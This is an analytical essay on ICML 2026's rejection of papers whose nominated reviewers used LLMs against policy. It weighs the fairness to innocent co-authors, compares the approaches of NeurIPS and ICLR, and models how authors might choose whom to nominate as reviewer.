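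An appeal may still have been possible. ICML may have given appeal instructions in private messages or in the part of the notice that recipients did not quote. Authors could at least write to the program chairs, and some flagged reviewers wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility.

These admissions give the method some independent support, since the people best placed to know confirmed what it found. They do not show how many people agreed with the finding, because Agarwal and colleagues gave no number for those who confessed and did not mention whether anyone disputed it. An innocent person had little reason to confess falsely after the paper had already been rejected, although someone worried about their reputation might have chosen to apologize rather than argue.

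The co-authors' position is even less clear. ICML's rules on misconduct deal with the person who commits it, and none of its public documents gives a co-author a role in the process. Chen could have argued that ICML's records were wrong, perhaps because the authors had replaced Ben as nominee, or that Ben had broken the rule but Chen should not be penalised for it. Any helpful organiser could deal with the first objection by email, but only someone with the authority to change the penalty could act on the second, and ICML named no such person.

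### The list of names

A flagged reviewer may face consequences beyond one paper, because ICML may share its list of violators with other venues that ask for it. ICML has not said whether the 506 flagged reviewers are on this list or whether it has shared any names.

The rule applies to individuals found in violation, so it should not affect a co-author like Chen, but it could matter a good deal for Ben. The ethics page gives no date for deleting a name and no procedure for correcting an entry. An editor who receives only a name from a list of ethics violators may not know that ICML made no judgement about intentions, and may assume that the person meant to deceive. If ICML does share these names, it should first ask each reviewer for their defence, and record it along with what they did.

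### How two other conferences handled disputes

NeurIPS offers the closest comparison, because it gave some accused authors a chance to answer and refused it to others. The case concerns its 2026 track for position papers, where authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes to the text. As the track's chairs explain in an account published by NeurIPS (2026), they ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram divides a paper into short passages and calculates what share of them it classifies as AI-generated. The chairs combined that score with other information:

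| Passages classified as AI-generated | Further condition | Papers | Chance to submit evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | No |
| 80% or more | An author had several single-author submissions, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper rejected | 79 | No |
| 50% or more | The author had declared no AI use, or had made no declaration | 22 | No |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Yes, until 15 June |

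The chairs rejected 178 papers with no appeal "under standard circumstances". The other 123 could stay under consideration if their authors supplied a version history. The authors had to identify a draft from before the use of AI, another from just after it, and the final paper, and then show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

The chairs put the burden of proof on the authors, arguing that the research community should not be burdened with making finer distinctions. Authors who had kept no earlier drafts could offer "well-motivated equivalents", but would probably have struggled. When a paper scored 85 per cent, its authors lost their chance to respond if one of them had another paper rejected, even if the others had nothing to do with that paper.

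The table rests on the principle that people deserve a chance to reply when the evidence against them is strong but not decisive. By that standard, ICML did not need to offer one. Its evidence was better than anything Pangram can provide, because the chance of error came from a random draw that the organisers controlled. The NeurIPS chairs cited a false positive rate of less than 0.1 per cent for Pangram, but that rate was estimated from tests on other texts and could be wrong for the papers they were judging.

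ICLR was more generous when it rejected 2026 submissions for citing publications that do not exist, an error typical of LLMs. According to ICLR (2026), its automatic search for such references produced many false alarms, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. Anyone can look up whether a publication exists, and the evidence was in the paper, where all its authors could see it. The organisers still set up an appeal channel in case they had made a mistake. If an appeal was worth offering after at least three people had examined such easily checked evidence, it is hard to argue that human inspection made one pointless at ICML.

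### Does strong evidence make a hearing unnecessary?

A hearing helps prevent factual mistakes, but there were few left to prevent about whether a reviewer had used an LLM. Few denials would have been believable. If ICML had written to all 398 nominees, it would probably have received many admissions, some excuses that nobody could verify, and some lies. Overworked volunteers could reasonably decide that this was not worth a month of their time.

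People also use hearings to argue about what penalty they deserve. Ben might say that he misread the policy, or that he used a chatbot to rephrase two sentences in one of his six reviews. He would still have broken the rule, but either explanation might reasonably lead to a lighter penalty. The phrases in his review can't be used to check either explanation, even if a false match is very unlikely.

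ICML could reply that explanations were irrelevant because its rule took no account of circumstances. Such a rule has an advantage, since a senior professor who knows the program chairs would probably do better in an informal hearing than a student they have never met. But ICML's published policies had left room for discretion, and its choice to give up that discretion does not prove there was nothing worth hearing.

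ICML could have solved most of this problem by giving reviewers and their co-authors a few days to send a short written reply, reporting errors in its records and explaining why the paper should not be rejected. Each reply would have taken much less work to review than the version histories that the NeurIPS chairs committed to reading, although ICML had about four times as many papers to handle. The replies might have saved very few papers.

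Strong evidence is a better reason for denying Ben a hearing than for denying Chen one. Ben's best defence would have been that he had not used an LLM, and the check had all but ruled that out. Chen could accept all of ICML's findings and still object to the paper's rejection.

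## Is it fair to reject a paper for the conduct of one of its authors?

Ben and Chen both lost their paper because of something Ben did, so the penalty on Chen needs its own justification. ICML can give a reasonable one to some co-authors, particularly supervisors who could have told their students to follow the rules, but its case is much weaker for a student whose professor broke them.

### The objection, step by step

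The co-authors in question are those who had no flagged review of their own. Their objection runs as follows:

1. An institution should take something valuable from people only for what they did or could have prevented.
2. The co-authors did not break the policy on LLMs.
3. They could not have prevented the reviewer from breaking it, because reviewing is confidential.
4. Rejecting the paper took something valuable from them.
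5. Therefore, the rejection was unfair to them.

Premise 2 is true by definition. Premise 4 is hard to deny. Nobody has a right to be accepted at ICML, but everyone who submits a valid paper gets a chance of acceptance on its merits, and these authors lost that chance. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on premises 1 and 3.

Premise 1 has a long history in philosophy. In *Collective Responsibility*, Lewis (1948) wrote that if he had to name one especially certain ethical principle, it would be that nobody can be responsible for another person's conduct. He called collective responsibility "barbarous". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), later critics are usually more polite, but many share his worry. One of them, Stephen Sverdlik, argues that it is unfair to blame people for a result they did not intend to produce.

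Lewis and Sverdlik write about blame, but ICML did not blame the co-authors. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (2025), in *Коллективная ответственность*, a Russian translation of a paper he presented in 1968, separates guilt from liability. A person is guilty if they deliberately broke a rule, and nobody else can take over that guilt. Liability means having to bear the consequences, which one person can do for another. If you guarantee a friend's loan and the friend disappears, you have to pay the bank, though you have done nothing wrong.

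The law also makes people pay for harm that was nobody's fault. Feinberg gives the examples of people who keep wild animals or work with explosives, who must compensate anyone they hurt, however careful they were. He thinks even a criminal penalty can sometimes be acceptable without fault, provided the person had some choice about taking on the risk and some opportunity to reduce it. He compares liability without that control to a plague that strikes people at random.

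Premise 1 is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that an institution may make people bear a loss for someone else's conduct only if they had a real choice about taking the risk and some power to reduce it. Co-authors had notice of ICML's penalty, but their consent to it was weak. The remaining question is how much power they had to reduce the risk.

Premise 3 also needs correcting. Confidentiality prevented Chen from reading Ben's reviews, but Chen could have asked Ben which policy he was under and reminded him to follow it. Neither would have disclosed anything about the papers Ben was reviewing. Chen could not have verified Ben's answer, and a reminder might have made no difference. But some co-authors have a great deal of influence over their reviewer, even though they cannot check what the reviewer does.

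### When the law makes people answer for others

Under the legal doctrine of vicarious liability, one person has to pay for harm that another person caused. The usual example is an employer whose driver carelessly injures a pedestrian while working. The employer owes compensation even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver properly. Feinberg's reasons are that the employer can usually afford to compensate the victim, while the driver often can't, and that the rule encourages employers to choose their staff carefully. Lawyers often add that a business that profits from an activity should also bear its risks.

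By these standards, Chen was not much like an employer, and ICML had more of an employer's control over Ben's reviewing. ICML decided who was qualified to review, assigned Ben his papers and his policy, had an area chair oversee him, and forbade him to discuss the submissions with Chen.

Chen did benefit from the arrangement, since ICML would not have considered their paper without a nominee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Radzik argues in the debate about historical injustice that members of a group can be responsible for a past wrong because they benefit from it, while Janna Thompson objects that benefiting from a harm is different from causing it. Even on Radzik's view, the source of Chen's benefit would matter. Chen gained from Ben's promise to review, but not from his breach of it, since using the chatbot may have saved Ben time but didn't help their paper.

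The two kinds of liability also have different purposes. When a driver injures a pedestrian, somebody has to bear the cost, and the law has to choose between the employer and the pedestrian. Rejecting Chen's paper compensated nobody. It did not get a better review for the authors whose work Ben had put through a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues wrote of the need for "disciplinary action" against people who break the rules, which suggests punishment rather than compensation. Feinberg is far less willing to let punishment fall on others. He thinks it would be barbaric, in normal times, to punish superiors for crimes that their subordinates committed entirely on their own initiative.

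A conference can reasonably apply looser standards than a criminal court, because having a paper rejected is much less serious than going to prison. But ICML cannot justify the rejections by comparing them to employers' liability. The co-authors had little of the control that makes that liability fair, and rejecting their papers did not repair any damage.

### Did the authors owe ICML a reviewer?

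Every submission takes up several reviewers' time, and ICML expects its authors to provide a reviewer in return. On this view, ICML did not punish Chen. Ben and Chen together owed ICML a set of reviews written under the agreed rules. They did not provide those reviews, so ICML stopped reviewing their paper.

This explanation fits the pattern of the rejections better than any other. Ben's paper with Ana survived because Ana had done the reviewing they owed for it. The 108 flagged reviewers who were not the nominee for any active submission lost no paper under the March rule, which makes sense if nobody was relying on their reviews to meet the reviewing requirement for a paper. If ICML had only wanted to punish people for breaking Policy A, it would have had no reason to treat those 108 more gently than the other 398. Agarwal and colleagues did not give this explanation, though in January they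 had described reviewing as something authors owe the community in return for a service.

Roman law had a model for a debt of this kind, the obligation *in solidum*, under which each person who signed was liable for what all of them owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* traces the word "solidarity" to this obligation. It did not matter to the creditor which signatory had failed to pay. If Ben and Chen owed their reviewing in this way, Chen cannot answer ICML by saying that the fault was Ben's.

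However, someone who shares a debt can also pay it. If Ben misses a payment on a joint loan, the bank asks Chen for the money before it takes the house. There is no sign that ICML gave co-authors like Chen the chance to write a replacement review, even though its area chairs may have needed replacements for the reviews it had deleted. Not every co-author was qualified, and those who were might have had conflicts of interest or known little about the subject. But an organisation that needs reviews and is owed them would normally at least ask the co-authors to provide them.

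ICML also kept most of Ben's reviews. The typical flagged reviewer had flags on less than a third of their reviews, and ICML used the others unless it had removed that person from the pool. It is odd to accept four of the five reviews someone had to write and then treat that person as if they had written none. If one broken promise casts doubt on all of a reviewer's work, that would be a good reason to discard all their reviews, but ICML trusted the rest enough to use them in deciding on other people's papers.

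The mismatch is worse for people who were the nominee for two papers. They had the same target of five or six reviews as everyone else, and those reviews counted for both papers, but one flagged review was enough to get both rejected.

Only one of the defences gives Chen a reason to accept some consequence, namely that Ben and Chen owed ICML reviewing in return for having their paper reviewed. They had not met that condition, and ICML was entitled to insist on it. But ICML should then have asked them to do the reviewing they owed, and it rejected the paper without doing so.

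### Was the reviewer acting for the co-authors?

Chen might also be connected with Ben's conduct because the authors chose Ben. People who authorise an agent to act for them are normally bound by what the agent does, including the agent's mistakes. Feinberg notes that this holds even for agents with a lot of freedom, such as lawyers, who are hired to use their own judgement. A paper's authors put a name on a form, and ICML let them replace it later, so perhaps they should accept the results of their choice.

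But an agent is supposed to serve the interests of the people who appointed them, as a lawyer serves a client. A reviewer who considers their co-authors' interests is corrupt. If Ben had marked down a rival paper to help the one he wrote with Chen, that would have been a much more serious offence than using a chatbot. Ben had to act for ICML when he reviewed, so he could not also have been acting for Chen.

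A guarantee is a better comparison. Feinberg describes a company that insures an employer against the dishonesty of a new employee. If the employee steals money and vanishes, the guarantor pays, although it took no part in the theft and had no control over it. By nominating Ben, the authors in effect vouched for him, and nobody forced them to choose someone careless.

But commercial guarantors choose whom to cover, charge for the risk, and know the most they could lose. A co-author may have had no say in the nomination and may not even have known who the nominee was. The comparison fits whoever picked Ben and anyone who knew his habits and said nothing, but not an author who first learned of the nomination from the rejection notice.

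On the review form, reviewers accepted that ICML could reject "my own submissions", a phrase that obscures this difference. A paper by Ben and Chen is Chen's submission as well as Ben's, and Ben had no authority to accept the risk of rejection on Chen's behalf.

### Can research groups police themselves?

If a paper can be rejected because one of its authors broke the rules as a reviewer, all its authors have a reason to keep that reviewer honest. Feinberg describes a similar arrangement in medieval England, where villagers had to stand surety for their neighbours. If a man committed a crime and his group did not produce him to answer for it, each member paid a fine. Feinberg thinks it too harsh to call this system barbaric, because everybody knew the rules in advance, there was no professional police force, and the system prevented violence. *Collective Responsibility* (2014), an economics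 paper, quotes the legal economist Richard Posner's similar view that the practice "may be efficient in the conditions of primitive society".

Feinberg would allow collective punishment for this purpose only if:

- the group already has very strong solidarity,
- professional policing cannot do the job,
- the arrangement is part of the group's expected way of life, and
- the members have some control over the people they answer for.

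He thinks modern societies almost never meet these conditions. ICML met them only in part. Some groups of co-authors are close-knit, while others have little contact beyond a shared document. Authors were used to losing papers for breaking anonymity or exceeding the page limit, but the policy Ben broke was in its first year. Co-authors could remind a reviewer of the rules but could not see the reviews.

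The evidence on policing is mixed. ICML's hidden-text check identified individual offenders by phrases in their reviews, so ICML did not need co-authors to name them. This removes one of the usual reasons for punishing groups. The legal article *The Case Against Collective Liability* (2021) describes courts and legislators imposing liability on groups when they believe the culprit is a member. One of its examples is a surgical team that is jointly liable for a misplaced sponge. A patient who was unconscious can hardly be expected to know who left it there. However, ICML's check missed many violations, and pressure from colleagues might have deterred some of the reviewers it did not catch.

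Whether that pressure works is uncertain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* says the US Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for all the enlisted sailors on a ship because several misbehaved. It reports that this damages morale and mostly fails, but cites no data. ICML has used its rule for only one year, and 795 reviews were flagged despite the threat of rejection.

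More plausibly, the penalty could deter Ben because he might be willing to risk his own paper but not Chen's, knowing he would have to face Chen afterwards. If so, the rule would work even if Chen never spoke to him about it. But it would work by threatening Chen's paper to control Ben's behaviour, which is what many people find objectionable about collective punishment. The philosopher John Rawls argued that we must respect the "separateness of persons", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as judging people one by one on their own actions. Someone who cares only about total benefits could accept Chen's loss if it protected enough other authors from careless AI reviews. Chen could agree that the rule had done this good and still reasonably ask why Chen should bear the loss.

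### Could ICML have rejected the paper for Ben alone?

A conference accepts or rejects a whole paper, so ICML could not have published Chen's half alone. Removing Ben's name would not have helped, because ICML requires the authors to be "exactly those individuals who made a significant contribution", and leaving him out would have misled readers about who did the research.

Defenders of the rejections can add that nearly every penalty hurts someone other than the offender. When a court sends a father to prison, his children suffer, but nobody says the court has punished them. Perhaps Chen's loss was a regrettable side effect of a penalty aimed at Ben.

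This argument is better than it first appears, but the children do not go to prison, whereas Chen suffered the same loss as Ben from the same decision. If Chen was the lead author, Chen probably suffered more. Eviction is a closer match. *The Case Against Collective Liability* mentions families who lost their homes under a "One Strike Rule" because of one person's drug-related activity. A landlord cannot evict a tenant from one-fifth of a flat, just as ICML cannot reject one-fifth of a paper, but most people who dislike that rule would see this as a reason to choose a different penalty.

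ICML could reply that other penalties also affect people besides the offender. If it banned Ben from submitting for a year, his future collaborators would have to wait or write without him. But they would know about the ban before they started work and could plan around it. Chen had already done the research and, after the abstract deadline, had no easy way to avoid the penalty. Rejecting a paper hurts everyone on it because a paper is indivisible, but that does not explain why ICML had to punish Ben by rejecting a paper.

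### Fraud and plagiarism

If Ben had invented the data in the paper, ICML would have rejected it, and hardly anyone would have objected on Chen's behalf. Innocent co-authors lose their paper when one author commits fraud, so it may seem inconsistent to protect them when one author misbehaves as a reviewer.

The difference is that invented data makes the paper itself bad. Readers cannot rely on its results, and Chen had no right to publish false ones, even if Chen believed them. The conference would have to reject the paper even if Ben had died after submitting it and there was nobody left to punish. By contrast, the paper that ICML rejected for Ben's reviewing was as good on 18 March as it had been the day before, and its authors could submit it unchanged to another conference.

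Co-authors are also in a much better position to discover fraud. Before approving the manuscript, Chen could have asked for the raw data, rerun the code, or questioned a result that looked too good. These checks might not expose a skilled fraudster, but they are all permitted, and a good collaborator should do most of them anyway.

Plagiarism is a harder case. Suppose Ben copied two paragraphs of background from someone else's article. The theorem in the next section is still true, and the authors could rewrite the paragraphs in an hour. Rejecting the whole paper would be partly a punishment, and Chen would share it. Even so, the copied paragraphs are in a paper with Chen's name on it, and Chen approved the text and could have run it through a plagiarism checker.

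Misconduct can also taint a paper without making any of its contents false. If Ben had arranged for a friend to give their paper a good review, its acceptance would be worth nothing, even if the text were flawless. Similarly, a relay team loses its medal when one runner was doped, even if the other three were clean, because his illegal speed is part of the team's time. Ben was careless in using a chatbot to review someone else's paper, but that gave his own paper no such advantage.

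ICML's rule on hidden prompts covers an author's other submissions as well as the paper containing the prompt. The March rejections are therefore consistent with ICML's other policies, and milder than some. But this consistency doesn't settle whether they are fair, because innocent co-authors on those other submissions could make the same complaint as Chen.

### "Only for their contents"

On its ethics page, ICML tells the people who run its reviewing that all submissions "must be evaluated only for their contents". Further down, it threatens to reject negligent reviewers' papers "regardless of the merit of the submission". A reader could fairly wonder which passage applies to Chen.

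Strictly speaking, ICML can promise to judge submissions by their contents and still reject a paper for an author's conduct. The promise is about how to evaluate a paper, and it is meant to stop reviewers from favouring famous names or marking down people they dislike. A desk rejection involves no such evaluation. ICML also rejects papers that exceed the page limit, and few people would say this breaks the promise.

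But the page limit concerns the submission, as do formatting and anonymity, ICML's other two examples of grounds for rejecting a single paper. An organiser can check all three by opening the file, and so could any co-author before the deadline. Opening the file would not reveal that an author had neglected their reviewing, because the evidence is in the review of someone else's paper.

Elsewhere, ICML divides responsibility the same way. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* makes reviewers "always responsible for the full content of their reviews", and its instructions to reviewers make authors responsible "for all content in their paper". Under these rules, Ben is responsible for his reviews, and he and Chen are both responsible for their paper, but neither rule makes Chen responsible for Ben's reviews. ICML does that through a separate rule, which the principle of judging papers by their contents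 doesn't support.

The same principle also gives ICML's readers a stake. According to the ethics page, people who attend the conference or read its papers expect a high-quality programme. Rejecting the 497 papers presumably deprived them of some that would have been accepted, though they had no part in the violation either. ICML may have judged that trustworthy reviewing was worth more to them than the lost papers, and it may have been right. But it would then have been weighing merit against enforcement rather than judging each paper only by its contents.

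### Four kinds of author team

How well the defences work depends on who the co-authors are and what they could do about the reviewer. The table leaves out the comparison with fraud, which fails in every case, and the argument that a paper cannot be divided, which does not justify the penalty in any of the joint cases.

| Who broke the rule | Authors owed a reviewer | Reviewer represented the others | Group could police itself |
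|---|---|---|---|
| A sole author | Yes | No others to represent | No group |
| A student, with a supervisor as co-author | Yes, with the supervisor sharing the debt | Largely | Yes |
| A senior author, with a student as co-author | Yes, but mainly the senior author | No | No |
| One author in a team of ten across several institutions | Yes, though nine could have helped to pay | Only for those who made the choice | Barely |

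When a paper has only one author, rejecting it does not punish anyone for someone else's conduct, because the person who lost the paper is the person who broke the rule. That author may still complain that the penalty was too heavy or that ICML should have heard their side first.

**A student reviewer and a supervisor.** Suppose a professor nominates her doctoral student as a reviewer, and the student qualifies by having two earlier papers. She probably made the choice herself, and it may have spared her from reviewing. She can also tell her group at the weekly meeting that anyone under Policy A must not use chatbots until the middle of March, and she can do this without seeing any confidential reviews. Like an employer, she can select and instruct the student, and she benefits from the student's work. Agarwal and colleagues had already urged group leaders to be vigilant about abuse in their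 submissions, and it seems reasonable to expect the same care with reviewing.

If the professor did none of this, she has little to complain about. If she did all of it and the student ignored her, she has a better complaint, but she is still like an employer whose staff disobey instructions, and Feinberg notes that the law makes such employers pay anyway. A second student on the same paper would have a much stronger complaint than the professor, since that student neither chose the reviewer nor had authority over them.

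Suppose a student is writing a first paper, and the professor who co-authors it is the nominated reviewer. The student could not have volunteered to review instead, because ICML required two earlier publications. The student could have asked whether any of the professor's reviews came from a chatbot, but few first-year doctoral students will ask that of the person who decides on their funding and writes their letters of recommendation. Senior members of a group police junior ones, so the threat of a shared penalty is almost useless when the offender is the most senior member.

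Even the obligation to review is hard to see as the student's in this case, except in name. A paper written only by beginners does not need a nominated reviewer, so the obligation arose only because the professor was an author, and only the professor could meet it.

The rejection is also likely to hurt the student more than a professor with several other submissions, because the paper may be the student's only one. One commenter on the forum Hacker News described doctoral students who feel that their graduation, funding and visas depend on the next paper. The commenter was explaining why reviewers cut corners, but the same pressures make a rejection worse for a student who did not cut corners.

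Another commenter in that discussion pointed out that newcomers often need someone else to do the reviewing required for their paper, and thought consequences were "well deserved, but hopefully not on the authors cost (if innocent)". That seems right for this student, and none of the defences gives a good reason to think otherwise. ICML asks reviewers to remember that a paper may be the work of a first-year student, and to try not to crush that student's spirits.

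Feinberg names joint authorship, along with business partnerships and sports teams, as a setting where collective liability comes naturally. This seems to support ICML only when coauthors resemble the people he has in mind, who largely agree with one another, care about one another's success, and share the risk of failing together. Two old friends writing a book fit that description. In a team of ten spread across several institutions, the person who ran one experiment in Toronto may never have spoken to the nominated reviewer in Zurich, and is unlikely to have taken part in choosing that reviewer.

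According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jan Narveson holds that members are less responsible for a group's wrongdoing if they could join freely but not leave. All ten authors joined the paper by choice, but the author list closed before the nominee wrote any reviews. The lead author could at least have sent the nominee a reminder. Most of the others had no practical influence, and adding more authors to a paper means a rejection harms more people, without adding anyone who could have prevented it.

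The debt is harder for this team to dismiss. Nine people were getting their paper reviewed in return for one person's work, so they cannot say that reviewing was none of their business. They could still argue that a team of that size probably included several qualified reviewers. If ICML had asked all ten for a replacement review, one of them might well have agreed to do it.

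## How far could authors limit the risk by choosing whom to nominate?

Co-authors could not supervise a reviewer's work, but some could choose which author would review. A good choice lowered the risk, but could not remove it, for a team that had several qualified authors and knew which were careful. In January, nobody could tell how much the choice would matter.

### A model of the choice

*Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (Song, Yue and Zhang, December 2025) works out how authors should choose whom to nominate under ICLR 2026's reviewing rule. As they describe the rule, each paper nominates one of its authors to review, and the conference rejects every paper that nominated an irresponsible reviewer. Under ICLR's author guide, however, authors with three or more papers "may" lose their submissions if they fail to finish their reviews. The model therefore fits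 what ICML did in March 2026 better than it fits ICLR's guide.

In the model, each author j has a probability pⱼ of reviewing irresponsibly. For each paper i, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the paper nominates author j and 0 otherwise. The authors choose their nominees to

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ pⱼ

where each paper has exactly one nominee, who must be one of its authors. The sum is the number of papers the group should expect to lose. A paper whose nominee has a 2 per cent chance of failing adds 0.02 to it. Nominating a second person would only add someone else who could sink the paper.

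This problem is easy to solve because the choice for one paper doesn't affect the others. The group can go through its papers one at a time and nominate the most reliable author on each. Computer scientists call this method greedy because it takes the best option at each step without looking ahead.

The greedy method's weakness is that it considers only the average loss. If Ana is the most reliable author on all of a group's papers, the method nominates her for every one, and a single lapse by her gets them all rejected. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Governance Outruns Analysis*, calculate the added risk. Suppose a group has k papers, and each nominee fails with probability p. The expected loss is pk whether the papers depend on one person or on k different people. But the variance, which measures how widely losses spread around the average, is k²p(1 − p) with one person and kp(1 − p) with k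 people who fail independently. For ten papers, the variance is ten times as large with one nominee as with ten.

### Limiting how often one person is nominated

Song and colleagues therefore add a hard limit on how many papers may nominate the same person. ICML's limit in 2026 was two.

The greedy method can fail when there is a limit on how many papers each person can be nominated for. Suppose the limit is one, Ana and Ben write a paper together, and Ana writes another alone. If they nominate Ana for the joint paper, nobody is left to nominate for her own. Nominating Ben for the joint paper would have avoided this.

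Choosing the best nominations is a minimum-cost flow problem, for which efficient algorithms have existed since 1972. Each paper must receive one unit of flow from its authors, and no author can send more than b units. Each unit an author sends adds that author's probability of failing to a total, and the best nominations are those with the smallest total. Because the limits are whole numbers, if the problem has any solution, it has a best one in whole units, so no paper's nomination has to be split between authors.

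Some groups cannot meet a hard limit at all, such as an author with five solo papers and a limit of two. For them, Song and colleagues propose a soft limit, which allows extra nominations but adds a penalty λ for each one:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ pⱼ + λ Σⱼ max(0, nⱼ − b)

Here nⱼ is the number of papers that nominate author j. Song and colleagues replace each "max" term with a new variable that must be at least 0 and at least nⱼ − b. This turns the problem into a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. If the solution splits a paper's nomination between several authors, the paper nominates whoever has the largest share. They prove that this rounding always produces valid nominations, but not that it produces the best ones.

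ICML avoided this difficulty by exempting papers whose qualified authors had all reached the limit, an exemption the model lacks. Under the March rule, someone with five solo papers could therefore lose only two of them.

### An example with three papers

Suppose Ana, Chen and Ben write three papers together, and all three people are qualified to review. Ana's probability of failing is 0.01, Chen's is 0.02 and Ben's is 0.05. The table compares three ways of nominating them, assuming they fail independently.

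| Nominations | Expected papers lost | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana for all three | 0.03 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Ana for two, Chen for one | 0.04 | 3.0% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Each of them for one | 0.08 | 7.8% | 1 in 100,000 |

The greedy method gives the top row, which ICML's limit of two ruled out. The middle row is the best that the limit allowed. With it, the group loses an extra hundredth of a paper on average, but a total loss is fifty times less likely. Under a soft limit of two, the group would move from the top row to the middle one only if λ were more than 0.01, the difference between Chen's risk and Ana's.

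Nominating each person once makes a total loss extremely unlikely, but it doubles the expected loss compared with the middle row. A professor with her name on all three papers may find this worthwhile, because she will almost certainly keep at least one. A student who worked only on the paper with Ben as its nominated reviewer gets no such benefit, and the chance of losing that paper rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent.

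The group may also be less safe than the bottom row suggests. People who work together often share habits and deadlines, so if one of them uses a chatbot in the last week of reviewing, the others may well do the same. At worst, the group would be as likely to lose all three papers by spreading the nominations as by relying on Ana alone, because it loses all three only if Ana fails too.

### Could the authors have used this advice?

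The calculation needs probabilities that co-authors rarely know. ICML rejected about 2 per cent of submissions under the March rule, so a group with no other information might have given each member a 2 per cent chance of causing a rejection. It would have had no basis for choosing a "most reliable author", and its expected loss on three papers would have been 0.06 papers whomever it nominated. Spreading the nominations among members would still have made losing all three less likely.

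Colleagues are less likely to know who pastes confidential papers into a chatbot than who misses deadlines. In ICML's anonymous survey, more than a fifth of the Policy A reviewers who replied admitted using an LLM, so thinking a colleague was honest was weak evidence that they would not use one.

Being nominated may also change an author's probability of breaking the rules. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes rewarding reviewers with credits, argues that people forced to review tend to do the minimum needed to keep their own submissions from being rejected. If so, the most reliable author might become less reliable when nominated against their will. But Ben might take more care if he knew that Chen's paper depended on him.

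At ICML, the risk depended mostly on which LLM policy the nominee reviewed under. ICML took no action on hidden phrases in reviews under Policy B, and Agarwal and colleagues report that no reviewer who strongly preferred B had to follow A. In hindsight, the safest nominee was therefore someone who insisted on using an LLM, which is an awkward feature of the rule. Authors could not have relied on this in January, because ICML had reserved the right to override reviewers' preferences. The option was also unavailable to anyone with a paper that required Policy A.

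A more basic problem is that authors did not know which penalty to plan for. In the model, ICML rejects only the papers that nominated the person who failed, but its written rules threatened all of a negligent reviewer's papers. Spreading the nominations is the safest plan against a total loss under the March rule, but it would have been the most dangerous under the rule as written. If Ana, Chen and Ben each review, and ICML rejects every paper by anyone who fails, the group has a 7.8 per cent chance of losing all three papers and an expected loss of 0.23 papers.

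### Who had a choice?

Most teams probably had more than one possible nominee. Xing and Brian examined all 19,814 submissions in their record of ICLR 2026 and counted each one's qualified authors, meaning those with an accepted paper at a recognised venue. No author qualified on 8.7 per cent of submissions and exactly one did on 9.1 per cent, which leaves about 82 per cent with at least two. ICLR gives a higher figure, about 20 per cent, for submissions without a reciprocal reviewer, but it counted the people on the final reviewing committee rather than those who qualified.

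Teams at ICML probably had fewer qualified authors to choose from than Xing and Brian counted, because ICML required more of its reviewers than the one accepted paper they used as a threshold. A team with only one qualified author could not choose whom to nominate. Xing and Brian point out that such a team cannot spread its risk, see how much effort the reviewer is making, or change its authors later.

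Even when a team could choose its nominee, many of its members had no say. When ICLR's organisers explained their submission limits for 2027, they acknowledged that people in large research groups "don't always have control" over which papers their group leader expects to co-author. A student who cannot keep a professor's name off a paper probably cannot veto the professor's nomination as a reviewer. ICML also closed its form for changing nominees, so authors who learned during the reviewing period that their nominee was overwhelmed could not nominate someone else.

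The claim that co-authors controlled the risk is therefore partly true of some of them. It is most plausible for a group leader who knew the candidates and picked one, and false for a co-author whom nobody consulted. Even if every team had chosen well and nominated someone with only a 1 per cent chance of being caught, ICML would still have expected to reject about 247 papers.

### Can any system spare the co-authors?

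Perhaps any conference that enforces rules by rejecting papers has to harm some innocent authors. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for a different rule, the cap on how many papers one person may submit. In 2025, caps at major AI conferences ranged from 7 papers per author at KDD, a data-mining conference, to 25 at CVPR, the main conference on computer vision. ICML published the proof in its 2025 proceedings, less than a year before the March rejections.

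Cao and colleagues call a set of rejections ideal if everyone over the cap ends up exactly at the cap and everyone else keeps all their papers. With only two authors, this is always possible. If Ben is over the cap and Chen is not, their joint papers cannot exceed the cap, because Chen is on all of them. The conference can therefore bring Ben down to the cap by rejecting only Ben's solo papers.

With three or more authors, it can be impossible. In the example Cao and colleagues use, the cap is one, and each pair among three authors has written a paper together:

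- Ana and Ben wrote paper 1.
- Ana and Chen wrote paper 2.
- Ben and Chen wrote paper 3.

Everyone has two papers and should keep one. But any two of these papers share an author, so if the conference keeps two, that author is still over the cap. If it keeps only one, the person who did not write it has no paper left.

This example shows that someone must lose too much, but not that someone innocent must lose, since all three authors broke the cap. A simpler case shows that sometimes an innocent author must lose a paper. Suppose the cap is again one, and Ben has written one paper with Ana and another with Chen. Ana and Chen have no other submissions, so only Ben is over the cap. The conference has to reject one of his papers, and either Ana or Chen then loses their only paper because of him.

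Since a perfect set of rejections is sometimes impossible, Cao and colleagues propose two measures of how unfair a set is. Both use the share of each author's papers that the conference rejects. "Individual fairness" is the highest share for any one author, and "group fairness" is the average share over all authors. On both measures, a lower number is fairer.

Suppose each author may submit at most 25 papers, a professor has submitted 26, and the last of these is a student's only submission. CVPR's 2025 system would have rejected that last paper, so the professor would lose about 4% of her submissions and the student would lose 100%, an average of about 52%. If the system rejected one of the professor's other papers instead, she would still lose about 4%, but the student would lose nothing and the average would fall to about 2%.

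Finding the best set of rejections for a whole conference is much harder. Cao and colleagues classify minimising the largest loss to any one author as NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. With a cap of one, for example, nobody loses everything only if the conference can find a set of papers in which each author appears exactly once. Finding such a set is a well-known hard problem called exact cover.

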